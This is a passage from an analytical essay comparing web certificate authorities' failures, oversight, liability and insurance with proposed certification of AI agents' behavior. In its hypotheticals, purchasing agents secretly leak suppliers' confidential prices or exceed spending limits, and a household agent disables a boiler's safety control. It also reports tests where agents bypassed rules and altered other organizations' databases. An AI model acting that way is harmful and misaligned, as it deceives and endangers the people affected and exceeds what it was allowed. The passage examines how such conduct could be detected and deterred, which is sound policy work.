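Malchow, Güldenring and Roth (2018), in *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem*, report that Symantec's rogue certificates included EV ones. The google.com certificate was one of these, and it appeared in the logs because Chrome required logging for EV certificates before it did for other tiers. Public logging exposed a failure that the EV checks should have prevented. Mozilla also found that the four partners had the technical ability to issue EV certificates but no EV audits. Most of the problems, however, involved domain checks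 and supervision, which matter for every tier.

### Entrust and the cases of 2025 and 2026

Chrome decided in 2024 to stop trusting new Entrust certificates more because of how Entrust responded to its errors than because of the errors themselves. Nelson and Rowley (2024), writing for Entrust's competitor DigiCert, present the case as a warning about failing to limit the damage in time. In one dispute, Entrust had issued thousands of EV certificates without a link that the EV rules required, and at first declined to revoke them. The missing link did not help anyone impersonate a website, but browser makers need to know that a CA will revoke certificates when the rules require it. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025.

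Chrome acted against two more CAs that year, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) dates the announcement to 30 May. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, Chrome would distrust only certificates issued after 31 July, citing a pattern of concerning behavior over the previous year.

Another 2025 case was more like the older ones. Fina, a Croatian CA, issued unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare overlooked them for months. The security practitioner Ryan Hurst, on his blog Unmitigated Risk, considers an accident more likely than an attack, but points out that nobody can tell afterwards what someone used a certificate for.

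The 2026 reports include breaches of more technical rules:

- SECOM's *Missing Prior Notification and Approval for a Cross-Certificate* admits that the Japanese CA extended Chrome's trust to two CAs run by another company without asking Chrome first.
- HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS* (2026) concerns website certificates that the Greek CA had also marked for identifying visitors, contrary to its own policy.
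- Firmaprofesional's *Chrome Root Progam Policy* (2026) records that Chrome itself notified the Spanish CA on 10 July that some of its intermediate certificates broke Chrome's rules.

These three reports suggest that browser makers now act against rule-breaking before it causes obvious harm. None of the reports describes an attacker obtaining a certificate for someone else's site.

A CA can survive a serious mistake if it responds well. In Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations*, Hurst praises the free CA Let's Encrypt for how it handled an incident. He also describes a 2019 software bug that affected Apple, Google and GoDaddy. All three revoked some certificates late, but they were open about it and had no history of systemic failures.

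### What the auditors missed

Browser makers require CAs to pass regular outside audits, yet audited CAs have failed repeatedly. Access Now assumes that DigiNotar had yearly audits, since it could issue EV certificates, but its security was still appalling. In 2015 researchers told WoSign, a Chinese CA, about two flaws that let people obtain certificates for domains they did not control. SSLMate reports that WoSign did not tell browser makers and that its annual audit mentioned neither incident. The public learned of the incidents a year later.

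Symantec's auditors recorded some problems, including the test certificates. But Mozilla noted in a draft that the auditors never mentioned the audit status of the partner companies, which turned out to be one of the biggest weaknesses.

Hurst explains in Unmitigated Risk why audits miss so much. The CA pays the auditor, who checks a small sample of the evidence the CA supplies. Auditors are usually accountants rather than security specialists, and they review a past period. An audit can confirm that a CA has a procedure for checking domains, but it may well miss a few hundred bad certificates among millions.

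### Failures that stay hidden

Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)*, examined 379 known incidents up to early 2019, most of them from Mozilla's public bug tracker. The CA involved had reported only 67 of them itself. Disclosure varied widely with the type of incident:

| Type of incident | Known incidents | Reported by the CA |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate fields that broke the rules | 146 | 34 |
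| Faulty revocation service | 39 | 6 |
| Wrong, misleading, late or missing audit report | 25 | 1 |
| Rogue certificate | 12 | 0 |
| CA or its partner hacked | 11 | 3 |

Certificate authorities (CAs) were fairly willing to report badly formatted certificates, which anyone can find with free software and for which browser makers seldom punish CAs severely. CAs reported none of the rogue certificates. In 52 of the 379 incidents, the CA knew the rules but put its own business decisions or testing first.

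Serrano and colleagues infer that tens of incidents are missing from their data. Eighteen CAs had reported at least one incident themselves, with 67 self-reported incidents among them and 145 that came to light in other ways. The other 59 organizations had 167 known incidents and had reported none. If those 59 had found their own problems at the same rate as the 18, they would have known about roughly 77 incidents that they never disclosed (67 ÷ 145 × 167). The estimate is rough, since a CA that hides incidents may also be worse at finding them, and it leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

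Counting incidents is a poor way to compare CAs. DigiCert had the most incidents, 60, but it had reported 22 of them itself and was one of the largest issuers. Entrust had reported six of its eight, one of the best self-reporting rates in the study, but Chrome stopped trusting it five years later. *PKI Incident Reporting Trends* (2025) collects 597 reports up to the end of 2021, but even a larger collection covers only incidents that someone detected and disclosed.

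### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency makes some failures harder to hide by putting certificates in public, append-only logs. A certificate goes through four steps:

1. **Submission:** Before it issues a certificate, the CA normally sends a preliminary version to several logs run by different organizations.
2. **Signed timestamp:** Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed period, typically a day. The CA includes these timestamps in the final certificate.
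3. **Browser enforcement:** When someone visits the website, the browser looks for timestamps from enough logs that it recognizes. If they are missing, it rejects the certificate.
4. **Monitoring:** Domain owners, or companies working for them, search new entries for their domains. Researchers search for other errors. The log's mathematical structure lets them detect whether its operator has removed or altered an entry.

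If browsers had enforced this logging requirement in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to log the google.com certificate for browsers to accept it, and Google could have discovered it in July.

The logs expose a certificate only after a CA has decided to issue it, so they can't prevent misissuance. They also help only if someone monitors them carefully, as Cloudflare's experience with Fina shows. Even a diligent domain owner can't tell from a log that a thief has copied the private key of a genuine certificate. A log also wouldn't reveal anything wrong with a certificate like Burton's for "Identity Verified", which correctly named a company and its domain.

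Certificates used outside browsers may not appear in the logs. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* explains that the CA/Browser Forum's baseline rules don't require logging, so a CA can issue an unlogged certificate for something like a mail server. Hurst describes a proposed redesign for browsers that would make this harder. A CA would first add certificates to its own public log and sign the log, so that publication becomes part of issuing a certificate.

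### How root programs punish issuers

A browser maker's strongest threat is to remove a CA from its trusted list, after which websites using the CA's certificates trigger warnings instead of loading normally. Its milder options are to block individual certificates (as Mozilla did with Comodo's), demand a public explanation or another audit, or require extra logging. Chrome's policy requires each CA to provide enough value to users to outweigh the risk of trusting it.

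Removing a CA also harms its customers, who have to replace their certificates even if they did nothing wrong. In 2013, Symantec's brands had issued about 34% of website certificates, according to figures compiled by Malchow and colleagues. If a browser had rejected them all overnight, much of the web would have appeared broken to its users, who might have switched to a more lenient browser.

Even DigiNotar was hard to remove quickly, because Dutch government services relied on its certificates. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* (2013) reports that the government arranged for Microsoft to delay the update that would reject those certificates. Some possibly compromised transactions with citizens continued in the meantime.

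Mass revocation causes similar problems. Unmitigated Risk's *CA Misissuance* reports that DigiCert planned to revoke tens of thousands of certificates within 24 hours, then added a five-day delay. Many customers could not replace their certificates automatically, and one sought a court order to stop the revocation.

Malchow and colleagues found that none of the CAs that Mozilla distrusted between 2008 and mid-2017 was among the ten largest. That may overstate the pattern, since their figures show that StartCom, which browsers also came to distrust, had about 1% of the market. But they are right that size gives a CA some protection. Website visitors bear much of the risk from a bad CA, but they aren't its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

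Chrome has made removing a CA less disruptive by setting a cutoff date. Certificates issued before that date keep working until they expire, which gives customers time to find another CA. Chrome still trusts the CA's existing certificates during that time, so this approach wouldn't be safe after a breach like DigiNotar's. Once the 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes takes effect in 2029, nearly all of a distrusted CA's old certificates should expire within about seven weeks of the cutoff.

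A CA might try to evade a cutoff by backdating new certificates. Serrano and colleagues found CAs that had done this to get around a ban on an obsolete signature method. Log timestamps make backdating harder because someone other than the CA sets the date.

### Misissued behavioral certificates

The web's certificate logs work because a domain owner can spot false certificates. Google, for example, knows whether it asked for a google.com certificate, so it can recognize a false one at once and has a strong reason to complain. The furniture maker could likewise watch a log for agent certificates that use its name without permission, although Sharif's draft makes such logging optional.

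A false claim about behavior is much harder to recognize. Suppose an issuer certifies that the purchasing agent deletes a supplier's confidential prices after each negotiation. The hinge supplier can't see the agent's memory, so it may suspect a problem only when a competitor starts undercutting it by a few cents. The furniture maker can more easily discover the truth but would be reluctant to disclose it.

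A behavioral certificate is misissued if, at the time of issue, its claim is false for the agent it describes or the issuer has not done the checks its rules require. In the hinge example:

- If the issuer never tested whether the agent deletes prices, the certificate is misissued, even if the agent always deletes them.
- If the issuer did every required test but the agent was keeping a second copy that the tests missed, the certificate is also misissued. The issuer made an honest mistake, but the supplier still received a false statement.
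- If the claim was true in July and became false when the furniture maker replaced the model in August, the certificate was properly issued but is no longer accurate. Someone should have revoked it.
- If the certificate says that the agent deletes prices in at least 99% of negotiations, a single failure does not show that the claim was false.

An investigator can't tell from the leak alone which of these happened. The issuer can blame a later update, and the furniture maker can say that it relied on the issuer's tests. To settle the dispute, the investigator would need the exact wording of the claim, the issuer's test results, a record of the version the issuer tested, and proof of which version was running when the leak occurred. Hurst similarly argues that, for agents in general, evidence of what actually ran matters more than a written policy or an auditor's sample.

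The certificate should therefore identify the tested deployment precisely, as an Agent Reliability Profile does. A public register could link this description to a summary of the tests, so researchers could look for issuers that approve nearly everyone. Recording refusals, which the web's logs don't include, would also help, because the developer of a badly behaved agent could try one issuer after another, as Burton did.

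Even with a register, some false claims would take a long time to surface. In 2011 the Turkish CA TurkTrust mistakenly gave two customers certificates that could be used to sign other certificates for any domain. According to SSLMate, someone used one to forge a google.com certificate sixteen months later. A fault in an agent may be harder to find than TurkTrust's error, which was detectable from the first day, because the agent may leak prices only when it receives an unusual instruction.

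### Who could police agent certifiers

Browser makers can discipline CAs because nearly everyone reaches websites through a handful of browsers. Agents have no equivalent to those browsers. The hinge supplier's order system might accept certificates from one set of issuers and its competitor's system from another. If an issuer turned out to be careless, each supplier would have to hear about it and update its own list of accepted issuers.

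Several kinds of organization could police certifiers of agent behavior on behalf of many recipients, but there is no sign yet that any does. AIUC authorizes auditors for its own scheme and could presumably drop a bad one. But AIUC also issues the certificates, and no outside body can stop recipients from accepting them, as browser makers can with website certificates.

App stores could refuse to list agents certified by an issuer they no longer trust. They already control what many consumers can install, but a company may run its purchasing agent on its own servers without getting it from a store.

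Cloud platforms could be better at detecting changes, because they host the software and might be able to show which version was running. But many have a conflict of interest because they sell agents or depend on customers who do, so they might be reluctant to reject a certifier that approves profitable products. Malchow and colleagues raise a similar concern about the web, where major browser vendors belong to the consortium behind the largest CA, Let's Encrypt.

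**Payment networks** see disputed and unpaid orders, and merchants depend on these networks. After the Comodo attack, Kyle Hamilton suggested a similar approach for the web in a discussion that Markham (2011) opened with *More detailed Mozilla statement; starting a discussion*. He proposed a central body that would bind every CA by contract and impose penalties, as Visa and MasterCard do with their members. Another participant replied that Mozilla's root program already did much the same, but Hamilton objected that Mozilla had no contracts to enforce. A payment network could plausibly penalize a certifier whose agents often failed to pay, but it would be much less likely to learn that an agent had leaked confidential prices.

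**Regulators** can compel companies to hand over evidence, which none of the others can easily do. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration with effect from 14 September 2011 (*Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener*, 2011). DigiNotar challenged the decision in court, as did notaries and bailiffs who used its certificates, and lost. But the registration covered only certificates for legally recognized electronic signatures. The ordinary website certificates that had started the affair were largely unregulated, and most browser makers had acted against DigiNotar about eleven days before the registration ended. Regulators also normally have authority only in their own country, while an AI agent can place orders anywhere.

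Payment networks seem the most promising candidates for policing claims about paying, and cloud platforms for policing claims about which version of an agent is running. For claims about confidentiality, perhaps only a regulator with the power to inspect records could establish what happened. Policing would be easier to start while there are several issuers and customers can switch between them. If one issuer certified a third of all purchasing agents, suppliers that stopped accepting its certificates would lose those customers until the agents were certified elsewhere, and the issuer would know that suppliers had this reason to keep accepting them.

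## How liability and insurance affect issuers

Regulators and payment networks can punish an issuer only after someone notices its mistakes. If an issuer had to compensate everyone who lost money by relying on a false certificate, it would have a reason to be careful even when nobody was checking its work. Insurance could add pressure, since an insurer may charge a careless issuer more or refuse to cover it. CAs that sell EV certificates must accept some liability and carry insurance, so their record tests both ideas.

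### What EV issuers must pay and insure

A CA can limit what it owes to people who relied on an EV certificate, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026) forbid a limit below $2,000 per certificate for each relying party or certificate holder. Suppose a fake bank site with a wrongly issued EV certificate costs three visitors $500, $2,000 and $40,000. If all three have valid claims, a CA with the lowest permitted limit owes them $4,500 in total. The common rules for DV and OV certificates set no minimum.

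The $2,000 applies only to "legally recognized and provable claims", so a visitor must first show that the CA owes them something. The CA's warranty mostly concerns its own checks. The CA promises that it confirmed the organization's existence and name with the official register, and that it took "all steps reasonably necessary" to verify the rest. If a forger deceives a CA that took those steps, the CA may owe the visitor nothing.

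The CA must also hold at least $2 million of general liability insurance and $5 million of professional liability insurance, which covers errors in issuing and maintaining EV certificates. A CA with at least $500 million in liquid assets can insure itself instead, provided those assets at least match its current liabilities.

Some in the industry had wanted a stronger promise. In *Financial Responsibility Issues Discussion*, a memo written for the CA/Browser Forum while it was designing EV, Kirk Hall (2006) of the CA GeoTrust argued that a CA should be liable for a false identity in an EV certificate even if it had followed every step. Hall asked why anyone else should rely on EV certificates if CAs wouldn't stand behind them. A CA that disliked the risk could keep selling ordinary certificates.

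Hall also wanted a limit. The director of a mortgage industry body that accredited CAs had told him that a total limit per certificate was appropriate so that the CA "would not be wiped out", and had suggested $100,000. Hall's proposal differs from the current rules in several ways:

| | Hall's 2006 proposal | EV rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | False identity information | Mainly a failure to make the promised checks |
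| Minimum amount | $100,000 of insurance for all claims from one certificate | Liability limit of $2,000 per relying party or holder, per certificate |
| Minimum insurance | $10 million a year for EV | $2 million general and $5 million professional |
| Self-insurance | Not allowed | Allowed for CAs with large liquid assets |
| Deadline for paying claims | Three months if the CA skipped required checks | None |

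The more generous amount depends on the number of victims. If ten people lose $10,000 each, Hall's $100,000 minimum insurance would repay them in full, while the current minimum would give them $2,000 each. If 1,000 people lose that much, Hall's insurance would pay only $100 each, while the current minimum would still pay $2,000.

### Terms that visitors never see

CAs publish "relying party agreements", which are supposed to bind anyone who uses their certificates. Schneier (2011), in *The Legality of the Certificate Authority Trust Model*, quotes researchers who read these agreements and other standard CA documents. They found no mechanism for telling website visitors that the agreements existed or letting visitors accept or reject them. Some nevertheless required visitors to decide for themselves whether trusting a site was reasonable, to understand the cryptographic software involved,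 and to cover the CA's costs if third parties sued it.

A court might well refuse to enforce such terms against someone who had no chance to read them. The visitor would then not have to cover the CA's costs, but this wouldn't establish that the CA owed the visitor anything. The most obvious basis for a claim is the warranty, which has its own conditions.

In 2018 the security researcher Scott Helme examined the warranties that commercial CAs advertised as an advantage over free certificates. Under DigiCert's terms at the time, a visitor who lost money had to meet conditions such as these:

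- The visitor had checked that every certificate in the chain was valid, unexpired and unrevoked before relying on it.
- The loss came from an online transaction, so a hijacked account alone would not count.
- The visitor had disputed the charge with the card company or other provider, which had refused to refund it.
- The visitor emailed a claim to DigiCert within 60 days of the transaction.

Hardly anyone could meet the first condition, because browsers did not reliably check whether a certificate had been revoked. Helme worked out the commands a visitor would have to type to check by hand. The refund condition excluded most of the remaining cases, because card companies normally reimburse fraud. A victim would also need a copy of the false certificate and a record of the connection, even though the browser had given no sign that anything was wrong.

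Helme points out that the warranty a website pays for does not cover the attack it seems to address, in which a criminal tricks another CA into issuing a certificate for the site's domain. Any claim then falls under the criminal's certificate, and the CA that issued it may offer no warranty. Symantec's terms also applied the limit to all victims of a false certificate combined, so a large fraud would leave little for each victim.

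Helme asked publicly for evidence that any CA had ever paid a claim and found no documented case. The chief executive of CertCenter, a certificate seller, dismissed the critics as inhabitants of "nerdville" and gave no example of a paid claim. Some years earlier, *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, by Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, also found no case of a CA paying damages to a visitor under a warranty. A CA could have settled a claim privately, but any CA that had paid would have had good reason to advertise it.

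### Damages compared with losing browser trust

The threat of damages can be weak compared with the threat of removal from browsers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a small CA earns $3 million a year, which would make it about the size of DigiNotar, whose annual budget Asghari and colleagues put at a few million dollars. The CA carelessly issues one EV certificate to a fraudster, who uses it to steal $10,000 from each of 1,000 people.

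The CA's expected damages are

victims × share who claim successfully × payment per claim.

If 1% of 1,000 claimants succeed and the certificate authority (CA) pays each of them $2,000, it pays $20,000 in total. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that browsers stop trusting the CA, and that this would lose it $3 million in revenue a year for five years. Its expected loss of revenue is 0.05 × 5 × $3 million = $750,000.

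| Assumptions | Expected damages | Expected loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 limit, 1% of victims succeed | $20,000 | $750,000 |
| No limit, 1% succeed | $100,000 | $750,000 |
| $2,000 limit, 50% succeed | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| No limit, 50% succeed | $5,000,000 | $750,000 |

The harm to the CA is less than its lost revenue, because it would save the cost of running the business. But even if only a fifth of the revenue is profit, the expected loss is $150,000, more than the damages in the first two rows. Removing the limit would make less difference than making claims easier to win. The CA's insurer would also pay much of the damages, leaving the CA with a deductible and perhaps a higher premium.

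Damages are a weak deterrent in the largest failures too, because a company can't pay more than it has. If each of the roughly 300,000 internet addresses affected by DigiNotar's breach had represented one person with a valid $2,000 claim, the total would have been $600 million, or 120 times the professional insurance an EV issuer must hold. Asghari and colleagues warn that if liability became stricter, other companies could put their certificate business in a subsidiary and let it go bankrupt after a breach, just as DigiNotar went bankrupt while its parent company survived.

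### What certificate buyers paid for

Liability also put little pressure on CAs through their customers, because website owners had little reason to pay more for a CA that was less likely to cause losses. A website owner can't easily tell how careful a CA is, and choosing a careful one gives little protection because any trusted CA can sign a certificate for any domain, so an attacker can go to the least careful one.

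Asghari and colleagues compared CAs' prices with their market shares in a large survey of certificates from 2010 and found very little price competition, although these conditions might be expected to lead all CAs to cut prices and neglect security. EV certificates cost between $100 and $1,520, averaging $622, and expensive brands had most of the EV market. GoDaddy charged about a tenth of what the market leaders did but had only around 5% of EV sales.

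Buyers were paying for services that came with the certificates. One security manager at a multinational firm valued help with managing and billing certificates for thousands of domains and dozens of legal entities. Managers also bought well-known brands because these were easier to defend to their bosses, shareholders and regulators if something went wrong. The largest CAs offered continuity, since browser makers would hesitate to remove them. CAs also competed on the size of their warranties, although few website visitors had heard of these warranties.

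Asghari and colleagues conclude that reputation was probably the strongest incentive for security, with removal from browsers as the most severe penalty. They doubt it worked well on the market leaders, which were hard to remove and may have gained customers when breaches at other CAs made buyers nervous.

There is little evidence that liability made CAs careful. They made plenty of mistakes, yet there are no known payouts, and the terms of their warranties made successful claims unlikely. Insurers may have demanded better security before renewing policies, which payout records wouldn't show. Even so, the risk that browsers would stop trusting their certificates seems to have mattered much more to CAs.

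### Who must prove negligence in the EU

A visitor who sues a CA normally has to prove that the CA was negligent, using records that only the CA holds. Article 13 of eIDAS, the EU digital identity law that also governs QWACs, shifts this burden for some issuers. It makes a company that provides certificates liable for damage it causes intentionally or negligently by breaking its obligations under the law. If the company is a "qualified" provider, meaning that a national supervisor has approved it, courts presume that it was at fault unless it proves otherwise. Victims of other providers must still prove fault.

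Suppose a Dutch shopper loses €5,000 to a fake shop that has a wrongly issued QWAC. The shopper has to show that the CA broke a rule and that this caused the loss. The CA then has to prove that it was not negligent, which would be hard if its logs were missing. If the shop had an ordinary EV certificate from a non-qualified CA, the shopper would also have to prove that the CA was negligent, and missing logs would make that harder.

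The European Commission's 2012 proposal would have put this burden on all CAs. Asghari and colleagues thought it might encourage CAs to keep better logs, but worried that stricter liability would favor established companies and that no single CA could pay for a major breach. The final law partly addresses the second concern by requiring qualified providers to have sufficient financial resources or suitable insurance. Providers can also avoid liability for uses beyond limits they announced in advance, if third parties can recognize those limits.

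The presumption of fault means that shoppers don't have to prove negligence, but those who never discover that a false certificate played a part in the fraud still won't sue.

### AIUC's roles and its incentives

An EV issuer's insurance covers the issuer's own errors, whereas AIUC's covers harm caused by the certificate holder's agent. AIUC argues that insuring the agents it certifies will keep its certificates accurate.

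Critics object that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, authorizes the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zack Korman has argued that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. A company that earns money from both the certificate and the policy has less reason to turn an applicant away.

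The same article compares AIUC with credit rating agencies. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gave an honest but low rating risked losing a customer, and when a highly rated bond failed, the investors lost their money. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certified, so unlike the agencies, it would suffer from its own leniency.

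AIUC's founders point to older examples in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in 1752, had to pay when houses burned down, so it set building standards and inspected homes. Insurers later funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani argues that insurers have a balanced incentive because nobody buys a policy if their requirements are too strict, and they pay for the accidents if the requirements are too lax.

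This argument is strongest if the company that sets the requirements also pays the claims, but AIUC does not appear to work that way. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the insurance, sets prices and earns a commission, while a partner insurer issues the policy and pays the claims. AIUC's commission may depend on how profitable the policies are. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, cites unspecified media reports that name the insurer Beazley as one partner.

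AIUC declined to name its insurance partners when it launched (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its competitor Armilla has products backed by Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*). A buyer who knows the insurer can at least check whether it has the money to pay claims.

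A hypothetical example shows why it matters who pays. Suppose a vendor pays AIUC $40,000 for certification and $50,000 for a year's insurance. AIUC keeps 20% of the premium and also receives 10% of the insurer's profit on all its policies. The vendor's agent turns out to be much worse than the tests suggested and causes $300,000 in claims:

| | AIUC | Partner insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Certification fee | +$40,000 | $0 |
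| Premium | +$10,000 | +$40,000 |
| Claims | $0 | −$300,000 |
| Change in AIUC's share of profit | −$26,000 | +$26,000 |
| Total | +$24,000 | −$234,000 |

AIUC gains $24,000 by certifying a bad agent, not counting the cost of testing. If it had to pay the claims itself, it would lose $210,000.

This calculation covers only one agent. A partner insurer that kept losing money would raise its prices or leave, and AIUC might not find another. AIUC's main reason to be careful is therefore the risk of losing its partner, much as CAs fear losing the trust of browsers. The partner also has more expertise than a website visitor and can ask for the full test results.

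The partner may still depend heavily on AIUC's judgment. Insurers usually set prices using past claims, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that AI liability claims are still sparse and that most insurers are narrowing or excluding this coverage. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that adversarial test results could replace past claims in insurers' pricing models. If those tests miss a fault, the certificate and the premium will both be wrong, and the insurer won't find out until claims arrive.

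Insurers rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated, but hundreds of certified agents may use the same underlying model, so a bad update could affect all of them and lead to many claims at once. The insurance group AIG misjudged a similar risk even though its own money was at stake. It had sold protection on highly rated mortgage investments and needed a government rescue in 2008 when many of them fell in value together.

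AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that governments should require liability insurance so that insurers have their own capital at stake when they assess risk. For agents, this would work best if the insurer chose the tester, or could at least reject one it didn't trust.

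### What the ElevenLabs policy covers

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for jobs such as customer support and sales, was the first company to use an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy. The policy covers data leaks, unauthorized advice and invented information that causes financial loss, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

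ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name the insurer, the maximum payment or who would receive the money. Goldman reported at AIUC's launch that its policies cover both vendors and their customers when an agent causes harm. This suggests that ElevenLabs' policy protects businesses that sell or use the agents and does not directly pay the people the agents talk to.

Suppose a hotel's voice agent wrongly tells a caller that a $400 booking is refundable. If the hotel has to refund the caller, the insurance might reimburse the hotel or help ElevenLabs compensate it. But if the hotel refuses to pay, the caller would ordinarily have to pursue the hotel, because the caller would have no claim under the policy. The insurance could still help the caller indirectly, because a business with insurance is more likely to be able to pay what it owes.

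The extent of the coverage is also unclear. ElevenLabs says that its platform powers more than three million agents. It also says that agents built on the platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that customers can complete the rest for their own agents. A caller can't assume that an agent is certified or insured just because it runs on ElevenLabs.

Insurance gives a vendor an incentive to prevent only the harms that lead to claims. Suppose a purchasing agent leaks a hinge supplier's confidential prices. If the supplier can't prove that the agent leaked them, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to demand better protection for those prices, even if the leak costs the supplier far more than an unpaid order would.

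### Suing a certifier of agents

Someone harmed by a certified agent may want to sue the certifier as well as the agent's maker or owner, especially if the maker or owner has no money. Their ability to do so depends largely on whether the harm is physical or financial.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person can claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence, and courts can presume a defect in some technically complex cases. The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses or damage to property or data used only for work. Companies can't claim under it, so it would not help the hinge supplier with an unpaid order or a leaked price.

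Even a seriously injured person would usually have no claim against the certifier under the directive. Suppose a certified household agent turns off a boiler's safety control and causes a fire. The directive makes the agent's manufacturer liable, along with the makers of defective components and, in some cases, importers and sellers. It does not list companies that only tested the agent. A certifier could become liable if it also supplied a faulty component, such as a filter for dangerous commands, or if it presented itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the agent.

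The injured person could still sue the certifier for negligence under national law, but the outcome would be uncertain. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to inspect the implants but had to act on evidence of a problem. It left liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the claim of the patient in that case, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent toward other patients.

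US law varies by state, but courts have been more willing to hear claims against certifiers over physical injuries than over lost money. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that *Good Housekeeping* magazine had endorsed with its seal. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, but refused to hold it strictly liable, as a manufacturer could be, so she still had to prove carelessness.

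A certifier's liability is narrower when a business has lost only money. In many states, the business must show that the certifier carelessly supplied false information and intended it to guide a limited group including that business, and that the business reasonably relied on it. The furniture maker might qualify if it chose its purchasing agent because of an AIUC-1 certificate, since the scheme is meant for companies buying agents. The hinge supplier would have a weaker case because it wasn't part of that purchase. AIUC's statement that certification doesn't guarantee safety would also make it harder for either company to argue that its reliance was reasonable.

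The hinge supplier could prove that it relied on a certificate more easily than the website visitors whose claims Helme considered. Its order system could record which certificate it read, when it checked for revocation and that it extended credit because of the result. The supplier would still have to prove that the certifier was careless.

A certifier could remove much of this uncertainty by stating in the certificate who may rely on it, for which claims and up to what amount. For example, it could promise to pay suppliers up to $10,000 whenever a certified agent exceeded its spending limit, and accept the order log as sufficient proof. The hinge supplier would then know what the certificate was worth to it. Before making the offer, the certifier would have to decide how confident it was in its own checks.

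## Whether tests can support a claim about an agent's behavior

A certifier that promises to pay suppliers whenever an agent breaks a rule needs to know roughly how often that will happen. Certifiers can check records, watch demonstrations and run tests, but this evidence supports some kinds of claims much better than others.

### What would prove each kind of claim

An identity claim concerns facts that someone has already recorded. An issuer can confirm that the furniture maker exists and has authorized its purchasing agent by making checks like those for an EV certificate and asking a director about the agent. A forger may fool the issuer, but the question has a right answer, and a second issuer who checked the same records would normally reach it.

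A single success proves a capability. If an agent reads a German contract and correctly lists the payment terms, it can read at least that contract. It is harder to show that an agent lacks a capability. An agent that fails to produce a convincing fake invoice may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, so another tester may later succeed with the same agent.

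Issuers can better support a claim about a capability when that capability depends on access. An agent without credentials for the bank account can't make a transfer, however skilled its model is. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes bounded tools, such as one that reads a file, from unbounded ones, such as one that runs any code. A certificate can describe a bounded tool fairly completely. An issuer can also truthfully certify that an agent can run code, but this gives the recipient little idea of what code the agent will run.

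Claims about an agent's behavior often cover every possible situation. For example, "The agent will never disclose a supplier's confidential prices" applies to any message that anyone might send. One leak refutes the claim, but no number of clean tests proves it, because there are always messages that nobody has tried. Zhou points to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that implies no method can decide, for every possible program, whether its output is safe. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, but Chan and colleagues describe meaningful guarantees about the behavior of AI systems as a subject of active research.

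An issuer can prove a "never" claim if software outside the model blocks the action, as payment software can with orders above $20,000. An engineer can read that software and try orders of $19,999, $20,000 and $20,001. Hsu and colleagues propose this kind of claim for platforms on which a company builds many agents, with some types of action "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". The evidence would come mainly from examining how the platform works, and testers would also look for a counterexample. The claim would not cover whether the agents did their jobs well.

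The wording still has to match what the software blocks. A limit on each order doesn't stop an agent from placing two orders for $15,000. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a rule meant to stop agents from changing another organization's database. The rule raised the share of these attacks that were blocked from 16% to 71%. The rest got through because the rule applied only when the agent used one particular command. A second rule, against processing a transaction twice, stopped 75% of attempts and missed the rest because some models left out the transaction number the rule checked. An issuer could certify that the software rejects a certain command, but these results would not support the broader claim that an agent won't change other organizations' records.

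### What 5,000 clean trials show

When no software blocks an action, tests can still put a limit on how often it happens. Suppose an auditor runs 5,000 simulated negotiations and the purchasing agent never leaks a price. Let *p* be the true probability of a leak in one negotiation. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no leaks is (1 − *p*)^5,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

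(1 − *p*)^5,000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5,000) ≈ 0.0006.

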